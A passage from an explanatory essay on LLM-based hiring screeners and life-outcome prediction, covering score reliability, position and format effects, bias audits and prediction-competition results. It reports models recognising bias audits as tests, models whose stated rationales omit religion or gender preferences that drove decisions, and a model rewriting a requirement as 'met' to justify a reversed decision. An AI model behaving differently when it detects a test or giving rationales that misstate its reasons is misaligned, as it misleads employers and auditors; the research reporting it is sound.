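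The evidence also comes from 103 people. In a sample of that size, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily appear as anything from 0.34 to 0.63, so only large differences between the methods would be reliable. The trained models were also at a disadvantage, because they were trained on an online panel and then used to score MBA students in China, while the LLM had been fitted to neither group. Part of the LLM's advantage may therefore come from this change of population, and a model trained on similar MBA students might have done as well.

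## Whether the same person gets the same score

A language model might rate the claims handler's CV 8 out of 10 in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, although it hasn't changed. Ratings that vary like this cannot measure her ability very well, however carefully the prompt describes the job. Older tools largely avoid this problem because a fixed formula gives identical inputs the same score.

### Why a language model's score varies

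A fixed formula adds no randomness of its own, but it can still give the same person different scores if its inputs change. The pymetrics classifier depends on how people play its games, and they may play worse after a bad night's sleep. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an earlier audit in which two commercial personality-prediction tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, gave different results when irrelevant details changed, such as the CV's file format.

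An LLM can give different answers to the same request. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and normally drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, so an applicant's score may depend on how many other people are using the service.

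Someone using an LLM also makes choices that don't arise with a fixed formula, such as how to word the prompt, whether to ask for a score or a yes-or-no answer, and which candidate to put first. If the answer depends on these choices, two equally sensible set-ups will give different results for the same person.

### What unreliability costs

Psychometricians treat a score as the sum of a stable part and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. Random error spreads the scores out without bringing them any closer to the outcome, so it weakens the correlation between the two:

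observed validity = true validity × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the stable part of a screener's score correlates 0.5 with job performance, the score has a reliability of 0.64, and the employer measures performance perfectly. The observed validity is 0.5 × √(0.64 × 1), or 0.4. If the employer relies on managers' ratings with a reliability of 0.5, the observed validity falls to 0.28. Error in the ratings only makes the screener look worse than it is, but error in the score leads the employer to choose worse candidates.

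The formula accounts only for random error. If a model marks down every applicant who took a career break, that penalty is part of the stable score and makes the model look more reliable.

### Repeated runs

In mid-2025, Webster submitted CVs three times each to 13 versions of popular chatbots, starting a new chat each time. Webster measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every run gives each CV the same score and near 0 when differences between runs are much larger than differences between CVs. Ten of the 13 versions had a correlation of at least 0.75, which researchers usually call good. The two least reliable were a version of Mistral's Le Chat, at 0.29, and one of Grok, at 0.08.

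Grok's scores for the same CV barely changed between runs, but it gave almost every CV high marks, so there were few differences between CVs for its runs to reproduce. The slower version of Gemini had excellent reliability, at least 0.90, yet the standard deviation of its scores for an underqualified applicant was 29.5% of their average. Reliability can be high despite this much noise when applicants differ widely, and these ranged from underqualified to highly qualified. The same noise would reorder many applicants near a cut-off, because they resemble one another.

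*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the problem for a related coefficient, which measures whether the items on a checklist agree with one another. In a simulation with a constant error rate of 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the scored answers differed. A vendor's reliability figure therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the applicants whose scores were used to calculate it. Zhu also points out that repeating one prompt cannot show how much the score depends on the prompt's wording.

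### The same qualifications in a different form

Equally qualified applicants write different CVs, and software introduces some further differences when it extracts text from a file. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 artificial candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV five ways: as bullet points, as paragraphs, with padding, with AI-polished prose and with the jumbled layout that file conversion can cause. Automatic checks removed any version that changed the facts. Six small open models then scored each CV separately.

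Rewriting the CVs changed which of two candidates the LLMs ranked higher, or whether they tied, in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. The results of two fixed word-matching formulas changed in only 4% and 5.2%, partly because the rewriting kept most of the key phrases. But the formulas were less valid than the best LLM, ranking the stronger candidate higher less than half the time, compared with 78% for the LLM.

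The models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Larger or newer models appear more consistent. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), informal spelling and filler words changed about 12% of a Llama model's decisions but only about 2% of a GPT model's.

### Scores, verdicts and rankings

Roy and colleagues compared six answer formats: a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four. For each of 14 jobs, they started with a CV that had exactly the required qualifications, then removed one to three of these or added one to three preferred ones, in every combination. This produced 15 CVs per job. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, assessed each CV 20 times at temperature 0.

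The table shows the percentage of jobs for which a model's average judgment correctly fell when required qualifications were removed from the CV. Each job changes the percentage by about seven points.

| Model | One removed: verdict | One removed: 1–5 | One removed: 0–100 | Three removed: verdict | Three removed: 1–5 | Three removed: 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 64 | 86 | 36 | 71 | 93 |
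| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 93 | 79 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 43 | 79 | 14 | 71 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 79 | 100 | 79 | 93 | 100 |

The comparison somewhat favors the 0–100 scores. An average of 20 scores will usually shift a little by chance, and half of those shifts would be in the right direction, whereas a verdict that stays at "shortlist" all 20 times can't shift by chance. But chance can't explain results near 100%, and the verdicts' failures are real. When a backend engineer's CV lost three required qualifications, MiniMax's average score dropped from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the engineer every time. The checklist format didn't solve this problem. With three qualifications missing, the models noticed the gaps between 26% (MiniMax) and 87% (DeepSeek) of the time.

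The same numerical score means different things in different models. The cutoff score that best matched a model's own shortlist decisions was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. An employer who switches models but keeps a pass mark of 60 may change who passes without noticing.

When the models compared candidates side by side, the order of the CVs caused a larger problem. All four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When the stronger CV came first, these two models chose it less than half the time, although some of their other answers may have been ties. When the models ranked four candidates, the strongest did best when listed last.

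### Noise that looks like bias

Unreliable scores also make discrimination harder to detect. Roy and colleagues found no significant average effect of caste-associated surnames, but individual scores for the same CV could differ widely. GPT-OSS scored one weakened CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, while Nemotron scored another weakened CV 78 under the protected-caste name Sneha Yadav and 55 under Sneha Jha. The researchers picked these examples afterwards from many results, so the gaps may be noise, but the lower-scoring applicant could lose an interview either way. In a parallel test with first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29 significant differences, including median scores of 78 and 85 for the same surgeon's CV.

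In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined whether the format of a test can create or hide such bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them in side-by-side rankings. To see whether the same happens elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered job applications, credit files and emergency patients, with names signalling race and gender. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked people in groups of four. The researchers specified the main test and 36 comparisons before collecting data.

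None of the 36 showed a significant group difference after correction for the number of comparisons. When four applications were identical except for the names, every model always declared a tie. The models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence of fairness between groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to describe the purpose of such requests, 89% of the answers mentioned a test of fairness or bias. Ties on tests this easy to recognise reveal little about how a model treats ordinary applicants.

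To disguise the test, the researchers mixed names with applications of different quality. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest group effect. The order effect was at least comparable in size, but the data did not establish that it was larger. Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect on the racial difference in ratings after a correction for the differing quality of the applications that carried Black and white names. Without that correction, rewording seemed to reverse the difference. For hiring, an additional test ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the biggest penalty in the charity study. The lending and triage tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

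Forcing a model to choose between candidates can create much larger false differences. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared ties in at least 94% of pairs when they could. Without that option, models overwhelmingly chose the candidate presented first, and in one comparison they appeared to select candidates from one ethnic group at only 39% of the rate for Anglo candidates. The apparent discrimination disappeared when the models could declare ties.

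### When the reasons and the decision diverge

A recruiter who reads a model's rationale will naturally take it as the reason the applicant passed or failed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help predict a model's decisions on similar cases, as they should if the stated reasons are the real ones. They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of employees who might leave or patients who might have heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different profile, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer.

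The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the errors. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved to save four women when the sexes were reversed. The predictors were language models, so the benefit to a human recruiter may be larger or smaller.

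Small but systematic influences are particularly easy to miss. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) added or removed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications and looked for details that changed decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. In hiring, seven models had hidden preferences about gender, race or Spanish fluency that changed interview rates by about three to five percentage points. In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. One rationale described the applicant's level of debt as a decisive problem, the other described the same level as an acceptable risk, and neither mentioned religion. The models' stated reasons did include many other details that influenced decisions. But a preference that changes one decision in 25 will seldom be apparent from a single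 rationale, even one that looks truthful.

Roy and colleagues compared the model's justifications with the CVs. An unauthorised request had reversed the model's decision in 93 cases, and all 93 justifications contained a new error or contradiction. In one of them, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" to fit the new decision. When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases.

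A reader can check the facts in the model's reasons, such as a claim that the applicant lacks a licence. The reasons are much weaker evidence of what tipped the decision. Changing the suspected factor and running the case again is a better way to find that out. Prompting for better explanations may not help, since *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that some prompts made explanations more convincing but less faithful.

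### How consistent human raters are

Human judgment is a higher standard in some settings than in others. The specialists who checked the CVs for Roy and colleagues disagreed with the intended order in 20.4% of their judgments, even though the edits were highlighted. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of counselling transcripts, reports a reliability of only 0.20 for a single expert's rating, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 for single ratings by three recent models.

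That comparison favours the models, because it compares one model's agreement with itself to different people's agreement with one another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) makes the fairer comparison between different models and different people. On four sets of English student essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale or less, while the harshest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Training and a shared marking guide evidently make people far more consistent than the counselling study suggests.

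Severity matters less when an employer uses one model to rank all applicants for a vacancy, since the same harsh or lenient model scores them all. It matters a great deal when there is a fixed pass mark. In one set of Portuguese essays, 56% of all the essays had passing reference scores but received failing scores from one severe model.

### How well the remedies work

Averaging several runs reduces random error. In the earlier example, averaging four independent runs would raise the score's reliability from 0.64 to 0.88 and its observed validity from 0.40 to 0.47, but no number of runs could raise validity above 0.50. In practice the gain may be smaller, because run-to-run noise is often a minor part of the problem. Sunkavalli attributed 7.8% of the variation in the Portuguese essay scores to repeated runs, 16.7% to differences in the models' severity and 14.3% to their disagreements about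 particular essays. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and all of the run-to-run variation. Averaging barely helped in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), where a model rated research papers. The model's agreement with the actual accept-or-reject decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed at about 0.05 however many runs were averaged.

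Fixed rubrics help when the model scores each criterion separately. A general impression of an essay tends to affect every sub-score, and Sunkavalli found that using a separate request for each criterion roughly halved this effect. A rubric can also introduce an order effect, because some models favour options at certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order of the options improved agreement with human raters in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the models with the strongest position preferences.

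An employer can find answers that depend on position by swapping the order of two candidates and running the comparison again. The number of such answers varies widely by model. On the same collection of article summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which nearly always preferred the second summary in those cases. Swapping cancels out the position preference, but when the two answers conflict, the employer is left with a tie rather than a judgment about which candidate is better.

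Letting the model abstain prevents these arbitrary choices, but it leaves more cases for people to decide. Castleman and colleagues found that in some of those cases, one candidate really is better.

Calibrating against human ratings produced the largest measured gain for scores with a pass mark. Sunkavalli adjusted the severe model using 100 essays that people had already scored. The share of essays it wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

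## How far life outcomes can be predicted

A score can measure the right quality consistently and still be a poor predictor of what happens next. An able, conscientious claims handler may leave after four months because her partner finds work in another city. One of Wang and colleagues' objections to predictive tools is that no method can predict social outcomes for individuals very accurately. If they are right, replacing a trained model with a language model won't help much, because the outcomes themselves are hard to predict. The best evidence comes from projects in which many researchers or algorithms made predictions from the same data and the organisers compared those predictions with what had happened.

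### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran an early test, a competition held from March to August 2017 and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. For each of 4,242 families, entrants received 12,942 variables covering the child's life from birth to age nine. These came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and from psychological tests and home visits.

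Entrants had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted the rest.

None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the squared error is 20% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone, so the typical error, in the outcome's own units, is only about 11% smaller (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

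Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a regression that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this regression, and many were worse. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. This suggests that the data limited the teams more than their choice of technique did, although all of them used 2017 techniques.

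Six outcomes are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and their R² values are hard to compare because a low R² means something slightly different for a rare event than for a common one. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the base rates in the training data as 21% for job loss, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction.

### Hundreds of outcomes from the same families

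Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, again using data from birth to age nine. They automated the work by combining different ways of preparing the data and selecting variables with 17 types of model, each with many possible settings. This produced up to 15,160 models per outcome. The model that scores best among thousands owes part of its score to luck, so they chose the best model for each outcome on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another.

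The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Cantrell and colleagues also measured what they call skill, the gain in R² over a regression that uses only the variable most strongly associated with the outcome. The median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

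Some outcomes were much more predictable than the rest:

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Darkness of the child's skin | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 |

Most of these change slowly. Height had one of the largest gains over the one-variable model, which used only the child's sex and reached 0.33. But when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine, the two-variable model reached 0.62 and matched the winner. The winning model apparently gained little from information beyond the child's sex and earlier height.

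Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Scales that combine several answers were easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median of 0.06 compared with 0.02, probably because random variation in the individual answers averages out. By the same reasoning, an employer should find a worker's average performance over a year easier to predict than whether they make a serious mistake in a particular month. But all these groups overlapped a great deal, so the type of outcome is only a rough guide to how predictable it will be.

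Cantrell and colleagues did not test LLMs or other recent methods, and they say that how well such methods would do on these data is an open question. They used only 2,121 families and kept the other half of the sample for a later check. A specialist working on one outcome might also do better than the automated procedure, although the procedure roughly matched the winners of the 2017 competition on the outcomes common to both. The six-year gap between the data and the outcomes probably made prediction harder than it is for agencies that look only weeks or months ahead. The test was easy in another respect, because the training and test families came from the same group of children in the same years, while a tool in use has to predict a future that may differ from its training data.

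### Births in the Netherlands

A few thousand families may be too few for complicated models to learn from. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that largely removed this limitation. Entrants predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. Births suit such a test because governments record them accurately and medical researchers have studied the role of luck in them.

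The competition took place in 2024 and had two parts. In the first, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a long-running survey of health, work, relationships, values and plans. In the second, 12 teams used government registers covering nearly six million people. The registers recorded each person's income, job, education, home and household, and identified their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, but held no medical records. A tree-based model won both parts. It combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

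| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the winning model | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Recall of the winning model | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| F1 of the winning model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| R² of the winning model | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| AUC of the winning model | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |

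The winners were far better than a simple model based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. The register result is still modest when applied to 1,000 people, of whom 150 have a child:

| | Had a child | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a child | 96 | 79 | 175 |
| Model predicted no child | 54 | 771 | 825 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The model finds 96 of the 150 future parents and misses 54. It also wrongly flags about 79 people, so nearly half of its positive predictions are false. It is right about 867 people in total, compared with 850 if it had predicted that nobody would have a child. The model makes these errors despite an AUC of 0.89.

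More data and more elaborate methods did little to improve the register predictions. The winning model used about 100 variables that its makers chose by hand, and ran on the software's default settings. When Sivak and colleagues retrained it on samples of different sizes, it improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 people. Combining the best models did not help either. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

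### Lives written out as text

Three of the register entries used methods related to language models, and the best two scored 0.57, just below the winner's 0.59. One team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight LLM from Meta, by training it further on examples of the task. For the model's input, the team turned each person's records into a short biography, which it called a "book of life".

Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Book of Life approach* why text might work better than a table. Most statistical models need one row per person and the same columns for everyone. Suppose James lives with his parents in Amsterdam until June 2019, spends six months alone in Leeuwarden and then returns to Amsterdam to live with Lisa, who has never lived anywhere else. This story is easy to follow but awkward to put in a single row, because people have different numbers of moves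 and housemates, and the housemates have histories of their own. Software can instead look up the codes in each register and write out the events as sentences. An LLM may also have learned facts that the registers do not record, such as that Leeuwarden is a smaller city in the north.

Memory and processing time limited the books to about 1,000 tokens, or three pages. The submitted version covered demographic facts, the person's latest household and their last ten homes, and left out most of what the registers contain. The team also added a phrase to each book giving the probability of a birth, as estimated by a separate tree-based model.

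The team says that this added probability accounted for most of the LLM's performance, and that books without it did worse in internal tests. The 0.57 therefore doesn't measure how well a language model predicts from a life history alone. Satish, Hafner and colleagues, who developed the model, report in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* that the plain books predicted outcomes more accurately than a simple demographic benchmark, and that adding the tree model's predictions improved accuracy further. They present this as evidence that the approach is workable, but don't claim that it beats conventional methods.

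Another entry put the winning model's probabilities into the books. Its F1 score was 0.50, whereas copying those probabilities and using the winner's cut-off would have given 0.59. F1 depends heavily on the cut-off, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an LLM given a good statistical forecast does not necessarily use it well.

A flaw in the data may also have helped the LLM slightly. Statistics Netherlands works out which unmarried couples live together partly from whether they later have a child, so some of the 2020 household records may have contained information about the outcome being predicted. Excluding the people this could affect lowered the LLM's score from 0.57 to 0.54 and the winner's from 0.59 to 0.58. Those people may have been easier to predict for other reasons, so the drop doesn't prove that the flaw helped the LLM.

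A different team entered a life-sequence transformer, which also scored 0.57. A transformer is the type of neural network behind LLMs, but this one was not trained on ordinary language. The team turned jobs, moves, marriages and other events into symbols, trained the model from scratch on about 19 million life sequences, and then fine-tuned it to predict births. This used around 4,000 hours on supercomputer nodes, each with several graphics processors. The model did no better than the tree-based models, which ran on much more modest equipment.

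### Why a small survey did so well

The survey's winning model was trained on fewer than 1,000 people with known outcomes, yet it was more precise than the best register model. Part of its higher F1 comes from the higher share of births in the survey, since F1 tends to rise with the base rate. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the survey model on data with the same birth rate as the registers, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.68. When they also lowered the birth rate in the test group, it fell to 0.63, close to the register model's result. But when both models predicted outcomes for the same survey respondents, the register model still had larger errors (average squared error 0.12, compared with 0.09).

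Much of the survey's advantage came from questions about whether respondents expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A regression that used only these answers had an F1 of 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. Without the questions about intentions, the winner's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and that of a model with access to all the recent survey variables fell from 0.71 to 0.54. The algorithms could not reconstruct people's plans from the rest of the survey. Registers do not record such plans, but a human or automated interviewer could ask about them.

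The survey and the registers also complemented each other. Adding the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. Experiments with smaller samples and fewer variables suggested that both the additional variables and the large sample helped. The survey figures are less certain than the register figures because the survey test group contained only 395 people. The 95% confidence interval for the winning F1 of 0.76 was 0.68 to 0.83.

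### A ceiling set by chance

Even a model that knew everyone's plans would make mistakes, because couples who try for a child may or may not succeed within three years. Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this matters. They drew a synthetic population from real survey respondents, keeping only each woman's age, whether she had a partner and whether she intended to have a child within three years. They then simulated births as follows:

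1. Each simulated woman gets a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declines with age, and a random age at which she becomes sterile. Both come from medical research.
2. If she has a partner and wants a child, she tries every month. Whether she conceives in a given month is a matter of chance, and so is whether the pregnancy leads to a live birth.
3. If she has no partner, she has no child. If she has a partner but does not want a child, she can have one only through contraceptive failure, which the simulation assigns at random.

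Finally, they fitted a regression to part of this population and tested it on the rest. The regression used age, partnership and intention, the only personal characteristics that affected births in the simulation, so its remaining errors had to come from chance. Its F1 is an estimate of the highest score a real model could reach.

The highest score a model could reach depends on how many births result from contraceptive failure. If the share is 1%, this ceiling is 0.96 for the registers and 0.94 for the survey. If it is 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings are 0.88 and 0.86. The winning models scored 0.59 and 0.76, below even the lower ceilings, so these kinds of chance cannot explain all of the errors. With the lower ceilings, they account for 0.12 of the register model's 0.41 shortfall from a perfect score and 0.14 of the survey model's 0.24 shortfall.

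The real ceiling is probably lower, because Sivak and colleagues left out events whose effects are harder to quantify. The simulated women never change their minds, lose a partner or postpone trying because of a new job. The ceiling could also be higher, though this is a smaller doubt, since genetic or environmental data might one day explain some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random. The estimate therefore shows that chance alone rules out perfect prediction, but not how much predictions could still improve. For most outcomes that interest employers, even an estimate like this isn't possible, because nobody has measured the chance of events such as getting a bad manager in the way doctors have measured the monthly chance of conceiving.

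### The case that language models will do better

The Dutch result is a poor guide to what LLMs could achieve. The team used Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model even in 2024, and gave it three pages about each person. They could not use the leading commercial models because the data had to stay on a secure computer without internet access. Current models can process much longer documents, and a fuller book of life might contain patterns that the short version left out.

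The most optimistic claim about life-sequence models came before the Dutch competition, in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish records of health, work, income and residence. They argue that such detailed data makes accurate predictions about individuals possible, in contrast to the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. Their main test was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected correlation measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the baselines.

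The baselines were life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks, but not the kind of tree-based model that won in the Netherlands, where a similar transformer failed to beat them. Predicting death with Denmark's health records may also be easier than predicting a birth without them. In any case, a score of 0.41 is far from reliable prediction for one person. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Christina Silcox, a digital-health researcher at Duke University, said she wouldn't put too much stock in life2vec's individual predictions, a problem she attributed to the whole field of life-outcome prediction.

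Better evidence for pretrained language models comes from Germany. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 52,000 people and tested it on 13,000 others. They described each event, such as the start of an apprenticeship or a diagnosis of diabetes, in a short text. They reasoned that a model that has already learned how apprenticeships relate to vocational certificates needs fewer examples to learn how lives unfold.

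Given a person's history up to some point, LifeSentence correctly predicted the type of the next event in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a popular tree-based method. Its advantage was larger when the prediction also had to get the person's age at the event right, with 35.3% correct compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. When the next event was a death, LifeSentence predicted it in 29.8% of cases and XGBoost in 10.3%.

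Those are real gains over a strong competitor, but the task is easier than most decisions about people. Some events follow almost automatically from others, as the end of military service follows from its start. Liu and colleagues also added a retirement at 67 for anyone without an earlier one on record, a rule that a model can learn perfectly. The model has to name the next event, whenever it occurs, whereas an employer wants to know whether a particular event will happen within a particular period. Better timing should help answer that question too, but the test doesn't measure how much.

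In *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017. They compared the models by average precision across all possible cut-offs. Random guessing would score 0.136 on this measure because 13.6% of people moved. A small LLM trained on the task scored 0.467, and a logistic regression that weighted words and word pairs scored 0.409. Both models scored 0.732 when accuracy for movers and accuracy for non-movers were averaged. All the models used text, so the study doesn't show how well a tree-based model would have done with the original tables.

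In the Swedish results, better information improved prediction more than a better model did, though the comparison is rough. One simple neural network scored 0.348 when it was given only a snapshot of each person and 0.429 when it was also given their yearly changes in work, family and residence, a gain of 0.081. The LLM beat the logistic regression by 0.058 on the same full histories.

Language models may help most when they can use information that older tools had to ignore. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays written by people born in Britain in 1958. According to its full title, the predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessments. The sample comes from one country and one generation, and the paper notes that today's pupils may follow different paths. Still, language models are good at turning essays into numbers, and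 a conventional model can't do much with an essay until that is done.

### Which errors a better model could remove

Three things can make a prediction wrong: the data lack some relevant fact, the method makes poor use of the facts it has, or something happens that nobody could have known about. A better model directly reduces only the errors that come from a poor method. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show this with a formula. For a person with record X and outcome Y, and a model that predicts f(X), the average squared error is

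E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and 30 of them will leave within a year. A model that uses only the records must give all 100 the same score. The best score is 0.3, which still has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Lundberg and colleagues call this first term irreducible error, because no method can lower it without different data. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an error of 0.25. The additional 0.04, or (0.5 − 0.3)², is the second term, which they call learning error.

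The irreducible part of the error comes from both missing information and chance. To study it, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American study, many of them chosen because their children's grades were much better or worse than the best model in the 2017 competition had predicted. Some children's lives had changed after the last data collection at age nine, in ways that no model could have detected from the earlier records. One girl began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy at an online school got poor grades in the one term when he worked in the basement, where he could play video games.

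Other facts existed at the time but were missing from the survey. One girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in difficulty. The survey also measured some facts too coarsely. Another girl rated her relationship with her mother "not very close", the lowest option, but in the interview she described physical fights and said her mother had sometimes thrown her out.

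An LLM might recover this kind of information if a social worker had recorded it in case notes, which can mention things that forms have no box for, such as a neighbour or a fight. That would lower the error labelled irreducible in the formula, but only because the model had more information. The interviews give little reason to expect a dramatic improvement. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the important facts differed from child to child.

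Extra facts also make learning harder. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there are 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model therefore has to estimate outcomes for most combinations from people who are only partly similar. More cases reduce the resulting learning error but not the irreducible error. A pretrained LLM may also reduce learning error by drawing on general knowledge, which is a plausible explanation for LifeSentence's success with a fairly small sample. In the Dutch registers there was probably less learning error left to remove, since very different methods reached similar scores and additional cases had almost stopped helping.

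Lundberg and colleagues expect exceptions to this general unpredictability when an outcome closely follows its own past value, as height does, or when the prediction covers a very short period, such as a day, in which little can intervene. The winning register model in the Netherlands was better at identifying births in early 2021 than later ones, and many of the earliest babies had already been conceived when the data ended. Predicting which hospital patients will deteriorate within hours may therefore be easier than predicting which employees will still be with their employer in three years.

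### Models that have not learned from outcomes

The LLMs in the Dutch, German and Swedish studies all learned from thousands or millions of recorded outcomes. An LLM screener that works from a prompt usually has no such training, so the scores of the models in those studies don't show how well it would forecast the same events. Missing information and chance limit its forecasts too, and it also has to estimate, without such records, how common the outcome is and how strongly each fact affects it.

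Such guesses affect calibration, the degree to which predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 people a 30% risk, about 30 of them will have the outcome. A model's probabilities can become much worse even if it still chooses the same people. In the earlier example of ten employees, the tool had an F1 of 0.67 and an R² of 0.28. Suppose an overconfident model gives 0.99 to the five people whom the tool recommended and 0.01 to the other five. It recommends the same people, so its F1 is still 0.67, but its total squared error is 2.94 instead of 1.725. Giving everyone the base rate would produce an error of 2.4, so the model's R² is negative, at −0.23.

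In the Dutch survey, people who hoped to have a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that period than people who hoped for one within a year or two. Sivak and colleagues compared a regression that distinguished between these timelines with one that recorded only whether someone hoped for a child within three years. The two models' F1 scores were similar, at 0.64 and 0.62, but the first had an R² of 0.38 and the second 0.26. An LLM without task-specific training might well infer from the same answers that distant plans are less reliable. It would need outcome data to determine how much less reliable they are among Dutch adults, unless its training happened to include the figures.

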